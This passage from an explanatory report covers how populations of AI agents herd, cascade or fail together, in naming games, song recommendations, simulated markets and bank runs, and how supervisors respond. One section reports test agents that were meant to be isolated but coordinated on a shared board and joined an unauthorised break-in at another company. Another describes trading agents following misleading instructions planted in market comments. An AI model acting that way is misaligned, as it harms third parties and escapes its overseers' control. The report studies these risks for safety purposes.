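Limiting each agent to four neighbours made both conventions easier to overturn for GPT-4o and Phi-4, but made Llama's favoured convention harder to overturn. A developer who tests agents in a population where any two can meet, then deploys them in a sparse network, could therefore overestimate or underestimate how stable their conventions are, depending on the model.

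The placement of the committed agents mattered more than most of these differences. On a network where a few hubs have many neighbours, the typical tipping share was 2.6 percent when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest neighbours. Passaro and colleagues conclude that an attacker would do best to take over the hubs.

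A simple calculation connects the three figures. The best-connected 2.5 percent of agents average 55 neighbours, against 8.6 for the whole network, so they take up 2.5 × 55/8.6, or about 16 percent, of all places in the encounters. The least-connected 35 percent have about four neighbours each and also take up about 16 percent. The outcome seems to depend on the share of encounters that involve a committed agent, rather than the share of agents who are committed. If this holds more widely, the number of agents running each model is a poor measure of concentration, because a model that runs only the hubs could have more influence than one that runs most of the agents.

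Some populations never reached agreement, even though all their agents ran the same model. When Llama agents could meet anyone and had to choose between "young" and "old", they remained split in all 1,000 runs at each size up to 10,000 agents and in all 300 runs with 100,000. When each agent had the same four neighbours throughout, every run ended in agreement. When Passaro's group kept the number of neighbours but reshuffled them before every encounter, the agents again failed to agree. Apparently they needed lasting neighbours to build local agreement, which then spread. A shared model is therefore not enough to produce an all-or-nothing outcome, which also depends on who meets whom.

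### Herding among agents with different personas

The game with names rewards agents for matching. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) removed this reward and asked agents to recommend songs. It adapted the Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each agent had a persona with its own background and musical tastes. It chose four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

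The researchers tested 13 models, and all the agents in a population ran the same model. For each model, they ran one population whose agents did not see each other's choices, and 16 populations of 720 agents who saw the running totals. In eight of these 16, the list also put the most recommended songs at the top.

Sharing a model made the agents predictable only when they chose alone. Two random halves of a population recommended nearly the same mix of songs when agents couldn't see the totals, but parallel populations of the same model picked different hits when they could. When the list put popular songs at the top, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models.

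On average, the totals shifted the agents' recommendations away from independent judgement about nine times as far as they had shifted people's choices in the Music Lab, or four times as far when the list was sorted by popularity. More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted. In 15 of the 16 human runs, people's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in the second half, but the agents' recommendations showed no consistent recovery.

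The comparison with people is rough, because the agents read lyrics while people listened to music, and people could sample as many songs as they liked. Hashemi and colleagues say that a matching experiment with people would be needed to rule out such differences. The results also concern how recommendations were divided among songs, which is different from whether an entire population acts. The results do show that giving agents on one model varied personas is not enough to prevent herding. Nobody has repeated the experiment with mixed models.

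Frequent conformity also does not always lead to a cascade. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, populations of 10 to 40 GPT-4o mini agents conformed in 55 to 65 percent of cases, but only one or two of the 30 scenarios at each population size counted as cascades.

### When identical agents need different roles

Besides copying one another, identical agents can do badly because they fail to divide up work. Suppose two agents each choose one of two tasks and succeed only if they choose different ones. They succeed half the time if both choose at random, but every time if one always takes the first task and the other always takes the second.

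Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Symmetry Trap*, prove that agents which start out identical and learn by the same rule can't reach the better arrangement in games of this kind, where each takes a different task. If one agent were slightly more likely to choose the first task, the other would do better by choosing the second, and the difference would grow until they had divided the work. But identical agents receive identical corrections, so no difference ever appears. They end up choosing at random with the same odds, and neither could gain by changing its odds alone. The result is often worse than if they had taken different tasks.

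The researchers also calculate how much the agents must differ for the outcome to improve. Adding diversity doesn't help until it reaches this minimum, and then the outcome improves abruptly. They report similar transitions in experiments with learning agents, with competing firms that choose how much to produce, and with language models in Hawk–Dove, a game in which each player does best by being aggressive while the other backs down.

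The proof is about agents that change as they learn, so it applies only by analogy to most working agents, which keep the same trained parameters from one task to the next. But tests of ready-made models support a similar conclusion. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), pairs of agents on the same model did well when both had to make the same choice and badly when they had to make different ones. According to the study, they did badly because nothing in their situation indicated who should take which role. Giving each agent a number might therefore solve the problem more easily than adding a second model.

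Larger teams lacked the pairs' advantage in making the same choice and did worse than the game-theoretic benchmark that the pairs had beaten. *Theory of Scene* (2026) likewise found that agents on the same model, acting simultaneously and without communication, failed both to divide targets and to agree on a shared one. Copies therefore do not always act in unison. When they do make the same bad choice at the same moment, it is a common-cause failure, not a cascade.

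### Seven hundred out of twelve hundred

The unauthorised attack described earlier took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Passaro and colleagues mention it as a reason to study large populations of agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board.

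A cascade is plausible because joining could have spread from one agent to another through the messages. But the agents were also working on the same evaluation, and most ran the same model, so some could have arrived at the idea separately or responded to the same feature of the task. The number of agents that joined isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

About 58 percent of the agents took part. The rise to over 90 percent mentioned earlier was within a smaller core group, so whether the event looks all-or-nothing depends partly on which agents one counts. High participation in the core group would be unsurprising if, for example, it consisted of agents that were active on the board.

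Nobody measured the agents' thresholds, so we don't know why roughly 500 of them stayed out. They may have had higher thresholds, missed the relevant messages or finished their work too early. The incident shows that several hundred agents, most of them on one model, can join in a harmful action without all the others following. Without a comparable population of mixed models, we can't tell whether more variety would have reduced the number that joined.

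### Would mixing models help?

Adding a second model changes the average threshold as well as the spread, so the effect of mixing depends on which models the developer adds and in what proportions. As a rough illustration, suppose the two extremes from the naming game were fixed thresholds, so that agents on one model switch once 2 percent of the others have, and agents on the second switch once 67 percent have. In an equal mix, a seed of 2 percent drawn from both models would bring in all the easily moved agents, and the cascade would stop at 51 percent. If 70 percent of the agents ran on the easily moved model, the same seed would lead to about 71 percent switching, and the remaining agents would then follow.

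Even when models have different thresholds, those thresholds may fall on the same tasks. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, six models that solved at least 70 percent of the tasks on their own gave in to a wrong group 10 percent of the time. But difficulty made models easier to sway, as in Hussain and Nielbo's study. Each of the 12 models tended to conform most on the tasks that the other 11 found hardest, with an average correlation of 0.48. Mixing models could therefore increase the threshold spread σ without removing the correlation ρ.

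The strongest argument for mixing is that a flaw in one model need not affect the others. Whether this prevents a mass failure depends on how readily the agents follow one another. Suppose a population is divided equally among four models, and in each episode every model has an independent 5 percent chance of a flaw that makes all its agents act wrongly. The other agents act wrongly only if the share of the population already doing so reaches a threshold. If the whole population used one model instead, everyone would act wrongly in 5 percent of episodes, whatever the threshold.

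| Threshold of agents without the flaw | Models that must fail for everyone to act | Episodes in which everyone acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | one | 18.5% |
| Above 25%, up to 50% | two | 1.4% |
| Above 50%, up to 75% | three | 0.05% |
| Above 75% | all four | 0.0006% |

Mixing four models makes a complete failure nearly four times as likely if agents follow a quarter of the population, because any one of the models can start it, but much less likely if agents wait for more than a quarter. A developer would therefore gain most by combining different models with limits on how much agents can copy one another. These figures assume that the models fail independently. The more their flaws coincide, the closer the probability in every row gets to the 5 percent for a single model, which reduces both the added risk in the top row and the protection in the others.

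## What happens in markets where AI traders react alike?

AI agents that trade in the same market can trigger one another's sales without communicating, because each sale of a share lowers the price that the others see. Suppose each sale lowers the price by 0.1 percent, and an agent sells once the price has dropped by 2 percent. Its threshold is then 20 sellers, even though it responds only to the price. If buyers become scarce and each sale lowers the price by 0.2 percent, the threshold drops to 10 for every agent with that rule, so a shortage of buyers is a common shift in their thresholds.

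A falling price does not always make more agents sell, though, because an agent that compares the price with its own estimate of the share's value will buy when the price falls far enough below that estimate. Markets suit experiments because researchers can set an asset's true value and measure how far the agents push the price away from it.

### Errors that do not average out

If traders make unrelated mistakes, one buys too much while another sells too much, and the mistakes largely cancel. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models' mistakes cancel too. It splits each agent's order into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the asset's true value and its price. The other part reflects everything else that influences the order, such as recent price trends, the agent's remaining cash or the tone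 of the news. We can call this second part the error for convenience, although Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it can include sensible responses to information.

Let each of N agents have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. (Here σ² is the variance of the errors and has nothing to do with the threshold spread.) The earlier formula for averaging evaluators' scores applies here too, and it is easy to derive. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

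variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows. The second term doesn't depend on N. It comes from the part of the error that all agents share, which affects every order in the same direction, so another agent adds more of it instead of cancelling it. Ross and colleagues call the second term the floor.

To estimate the floor, they had seven models trade in 64 invented scenarios that varied in the gap between value and price, the price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and fitted a straight line relating its orders to the gap. They then correlated the variation that the line didn't explain for all 21 pairs of models.

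A single model's error had a variance of 0.021, and the variance floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The table shows what the formula gives for these figures.

| Number of models averaged | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.010 |

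Eight models achieve nearly all the possible improvement. Even an unlimited number would reduce the typical size of the error (its standard deviation) by only 31 percent.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Two factors, the pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company, together explained 47 percent of the variation in correlation among pairs when the researchers measured capability by users' ratings, and 58 percent when they used a test of knowledge and reasoning. Coming from the same company had no significant effect in either case. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more companies does not address the main source of the correlation.

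The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. The analysis reports no correction for this, which probably makes the link with capability look more certain than it is. The test of whether sharing a company matters is even weaker. The paper lists two models each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect, which Kim and colleagues did find in their much larger comparison of wrong answers.

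The higher correlation among more capable models could also be partly because their answers are steadier. If a weaker model answers more erratically, its average over five answers contains more noise, which lowers its correlation with every other model. The panel also included no comparison between copies of the same model, the case that matters most for agents on a shared model.

### Good information and bad information

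Ross and colleagues then put three of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, into a simulated market. Each market contained agents that all ran on the same model, plus "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The price rose or fell in proportion to the agents' net purchases. Each simulation lasted 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The language-model agents saw a noisy estimate of that value.

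With all three models, the price followed the true value more closely as these agents replaced noise traders. When every trader ran on a language model, the gap between price and value was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded most cautiously when the price was wrong. Acting alike helped here because the agents all pushed the price in the right direction.

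In the next test, every agent read eight market comments in each round. Every order still moved the price towards the true value when the comments were a mix of ordinary remarks. When all eight claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the share of orders that moved the price that way fell to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet. Once language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

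This was mainly a common-cause failure, because every agent read the same misleading text and none needed to see another agent sell before selling. The falling price was actually a reason to stop selling, since a trader who believes a share is worth 78 should buy when it falls to 60.

The size of the error is weaker evidence about real markets than it seems. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether the agents followed instructions. An agent that obeyed perfectly would have aimed for a price of about 77 to 80 when the true value was 100, so a large error was built into the design. A pessimistic newspaper article beside more optimistic ones might well have had a weaker effect. Ross and colleagues also ran only three simulations for each condition, compared with five in the earlier test.

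They varied the share of language-model traders but did not test whether errors persist as the total number of traders grows, which they say still needs an experiment. No market contained a mixture of language models, but their theory suggests when one would help. It divides the variance of an agent's error into a part common to its model family, a part common to everyone in the same environment, and a part unique to the agent. If these make up 40, 30 and 30 percent of the variance, the errors of two agents have a correlation of 0.7 when they come from the same family and 0.3 when they come from different families. In a large population, dividing the agents equally among four independent families would lower the average correlation, and with it the floor, from 0.7 to 0.4.

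If almost all the shared error came from the news, the same change would achieve very little. Ross and colleagues believe the largest common influence in their market was the agents' identical starting cash and holdings, which led them to reach their trading limits at similar times. Real investors start with different portfolios, which could lower the correlation even if they used the same model.

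### Traders that ignore the crowd

An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists seems to suggest the opposite. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) repeated a 2009 laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, replacing them with language models. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Traders also saw all earlier trades and a price that responded to those trades. For each possible signal, they said whether they would buy, sell or do nothing.

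In one version, everyone knew that the asset's value had changed. The price correctly reflected all the earlier trades, and a trader did best by following the signal. In the other, the value changed with a probability of only 15 percent, and only the informed traders knew that it had. The price moved too slowly, so a trader could profit more by ignoring the signal and joining the crowd. The table averages the results of four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

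| Decision | Professionals, change certain | Models, change certain | Professionals, change uncertain | Models, change uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Made the same trade as the crowd, whatever the signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |

The decisions in the last row are a subset of those in the row above. The models never followed the crowd, and when they ignored their own signal and traded, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could therefore make bubbles less common.

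But the models avoided the crowd partly by overlooking the information in earlier trades. In one session, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it planned to buy in the first case and sell in the second. Those values ignored the earlier trades. Given those trades, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, both above the price, so buying was right either way. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models joined the crowd in 47 percent of decisions. A bank that tuned its agents for profit might therefore make them more likely to herd.

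Traders who follow their private signals act differently only if those signals differ. If they all receive the same signal, they are all wrong at once 30 percent of the time, like the earlier agents that shared a single random draw. Hansen and Lee's agents had separate signals, while those in Ross and colleagues' test read the same comments. The two results are compatible, because an agent that trusts its own information and ignores other traders would do well in Hansen and Lee's experiment and badly in Ross and colleagues' test.

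Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varied how much the documents used by trading agents overlapped. The agents looked up documents before deciding how to trade cryptocurrency. They could not communicate, and they traded on historical, minute-by-minute data, so their trades could not affect prices. When no two agents used the same documents, the correlation between their trades averaged 0.04, even though they all saw the same market data. It rose to 0.41 when they all used exactly the same documents. For 100 agents, that increase would multiply the variance of their average trade by about eight, if the variance of each agent's own trades stayed the same. Individual profits didn't consistently improve as the overlap grew.

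This suggests that giving agents separate sources of information can make them react less alike without changing their model. That may be hard in practice, because most traders would want to know about an important announcement immediately.

The models can also share odd biases unrelated to the news. In Hansen and Lee's original design, white signalled good news and blue signalled bad news. When green meant good and red meant bad, the models followed the signal in 98.5 percent of decisions. When the researchers swapped green and red, the share fell to 50.8 percent, and in another 25 percent the models traded against their signal. The same association between red and bad news could mislead many agents at once, and a firm that tested its agents only with the usual colours would miss it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may handle the colours better.

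*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) casts doubt on the rationality of AI traders. It reports that language-model traders show pronounced behavioural tendencies familiar from human investors, and that they act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. It proposes that regulators could stabilise markets by adding "cognitive guardrails" to the agents' prompts. These might well help, but if every agent received the same guardrail, a badly worded sentence in it would be another reason for them to react alike.

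### When selling leads to more selling

Simulated bank runs come closer to a threshold cascade, because each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes a simulation in which 15 agents running on the same model had deposits in one bank and decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. They could not communicate or see individual withdrawals, only their own position and the bank's finances one round earlier. The bank paid the first withdrawals from its cash and then had to sell assets at a discount, which left less for the remaining depositors.

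The bank failed in 77 percent of these simulations, although it would have survived if enough depositors had stayed. It failed every time with four of the seven models. Each model was used in five simulations, so the bank must have survived in about eight of the 15 simulations with the other three. The choice of model mattered, and a shared model did not always lead to a run. In a second setting, eight lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans, and the company defaulted in 83 percent of the simulations.

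Fu and colleagues also tested crowdfunding, where agents had to put money in rather than leave it there. Only 23 percent of those projects failed to launch. An agent that waited did no damage, and the others could still reach the target later.

The failure rates are not forecasts, because Fu and colleagues chose financial conditions under which both success and failure were possible. They also did not compare the agents with people or with mixed groups of models. The result does show that agents can bring down a bank through its balance sheet alone, without being told to cause trouble and without exchanging messages.

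The effect of AI share traders that react alike depends largely on whether they buy or sell when prices fall. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, measured how three recent models traded a single holding, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. One simulation started from a crash the size of the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and soon recovered. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Agents that bought would presumably have softened it, so knowing only that traders share a model isn't enough to predict whether they will make a crash better or worse.

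### Shared limits that reduce losses

Traders can also have the same safety rules. Many funds limit their borrowing and cut their positions when prices become volatile. If they all do this at once, their sales might make a crash worse, but smaller positions also leave them with less to lose.

*Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk* simulated traders whose rules adapt to their profits and losses. Greater similarity almost always led them to hold more of the same positions. It had a less consistent effect on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. When trades moved prices strongly and the traders learned quickly, similarity reduced those losses because volatility rose for everyone at once, the shared limits took effect across the market, and all the traders reduced their exposure.

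The simulation then separated the effects of three things that traders might share. Shared signals mainly made periods of stress last longer, while shared learning rules made them start more often. Shared risk models alone had a smaller effect. A supervisor who only counted how many firms use the same AI provider would miss these differences, because two firms might share a model but use different data and loss limits. The simulated traders were adaptive rules, not language models, and the benefit of similarity appeared only under some conditions.

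### How a freight market undid a consensus

A market's rules can also keep AI agents from all choosing the same option. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies that each sent one load a day and used a language model to rank 20 transport firms. Each load went to the company's first choice if that firm had room, and otherwise to its second or third. Transport firms raised their prices when they attracted too much demand, and customers rated the firms after each delivery.

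On the first day, agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gave between 14 and 37 of their 50 first choices to a single firm, depending on the run. Agents on Claude and Gemini chose the same favourite when they faced the same set of firms. No agent had seen another's choice, so the agreement came from judging the same information in similar ways rather than from a cascade.

The consensus did not last, because the favourite could not carry everyone's freight. Its price reached the maximum allowed within 13 days in one run, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent. The combined share of the three most popular firms fell from 79 to 42 percent, compared with 18 percent if the agents had chosen at random. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost its position later but ended with a similar share. They therefore attribute the spread of demand to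 capacity limits and the speed of that spread to prices.

The correction raised the average price customers paid by about 80 percent and halved their gain from trade. Showing each agent how much room every firm had left worked much better. It lowered the final share of the top three firms from 46 to 29 percent and roughly doubled the customers' gain, and fewer loads went undelivered.

Dividing the customers among the three companies' models reduced that share only from 46 to 41 percent, and with five runs, the difference could be due to chance. Mixing models may still help a little, but the models agreed too often at the start for it to help much.

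Ezaki and colleagues also replaced the language models with a fixed scoring rule that was identical for every customer. When all 20 firms were on each customer's list, only 23 percent of loads found a carrier, compared with around 90 percent for the language models. The language-model agents sampled their answers, and their instructions gave them five different priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Copies of a model can therefore agree strongly on a favourite and still choose less uniformly than a single fixed rule would.

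Prices won't always undo a consensus as they did in the freight market, where crowding made the popular choice less attractive. In a bank run, each withdrawal makes leaving more attractive to those who remain, so similar agents are much more dangerous there.

### What financial supervisors have found

Supervisors have studied both the concentration of AI providers and the chance of common reactions, but have little data on either. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates national financial authorities, examined how much banks rely on a few AI suppliers and whether the banks could replace them. The board's report lists dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets among the risks that are "particularly difficult to monitor", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). A month later, Oezcan (2025),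 a member of the board's secretariat, said in a presentation that AI adoption was not yet transformational and that existing rules covered many of the weaknesses.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that firms using more advanced AI could take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. A year later, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms did not yet appear to use generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could increase rapidly. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she said at a European Central Bank forum that June that agents could amplify volatility if they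 responded similarly to the same triggers, and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic.

Members of a consortium that the Bank of England set up with industry noted that suppliers can change their AI models at short notice, and identified dependence on these suppliers as a possible source of correlated risk (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

Britain has a regime for supervising outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any company under it, though preparations were advancing. The regime concerns failures and disruptions in a supplier's services, such as a model that stops working. It might not cover a model that works normally but leads all its users to sell.

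### Halts, delays and stress tests

A trading halt can interrupt a cascade because it stops early sales from moving the price that later sellers would react to. It also gives people time to check a report before more agents act on it. But it does not change how the agents interpret that report, so if the report is still uncorrected when trading resumes, they may all sell then.

Whether a trading halt prevents a crash depends heavily on when it starts and where it operates. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, a single false headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold its whole holding at once and all their orders arrived almost together. The pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with such headlines. Automatic halts that froze orders without waiting for a language model, and strict loss limits outside the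 model, prevented the crash and removed the extra damage from agents that sold on falling prices.

Such controls are rare in published designs. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found that none described a halt that worked without waiting for a language model. In the seven systems with public code, nothing outside the model enforced a limit on losses or positions. Commercial systems may have better protection, since a bank's ordinary trading controls can apply to an agent's orders too. The limit's design also matters, because a rule that forced every agent to sell at the same price would give them all the same threshold.

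Agents could also respond at different times. Suppose 400 agents read a false report that its publisher corrects after ten minutes. If they all react at once, all 400 sell. If each waits a random time of up to an hour, only about 67 sell before the correction. But if the remaining agents watch the price, those 67 sales might be enough to make them sell too, so staggering can turn a common reaction into a cascade. Staggering works best when somebody is likely to correct the error quickly and agents don't treat a falling price as a reason to sell. If the report is true, waiting costs traders money, so each has an incentive to avoid the delay.

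In the bank-run simulations, Fu and colleagues let depositors form coalitions whose members had to give notice before leaving. This cut the failure rate from 77 to 26 percent. For the company's loans, unpaid agreements proposed by the borrower worked better. Paying agents to stay helped less than might be expected, and fewer agents committed early when the bank or borrower offered payment. Across the settings, commitments were most effective when many agents made them before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. An operator could not count on negotiating such an agreement once a run had started.

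A supervisor cannot use halts or commitments to predict which events will make agents react alike. The Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England for stress tests designed for AI. Breeden replied that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests, and was working with other countries on simulations to find the conditions under which trading agents might herd. A useful test would give agents from many firms the same shock at the same time, since separate tests cannot show whether the firms' errors coincide. It would also need to include many different shocks, because agents that trade normally after a rise in interest rates may still sell together after a false report about a bank.
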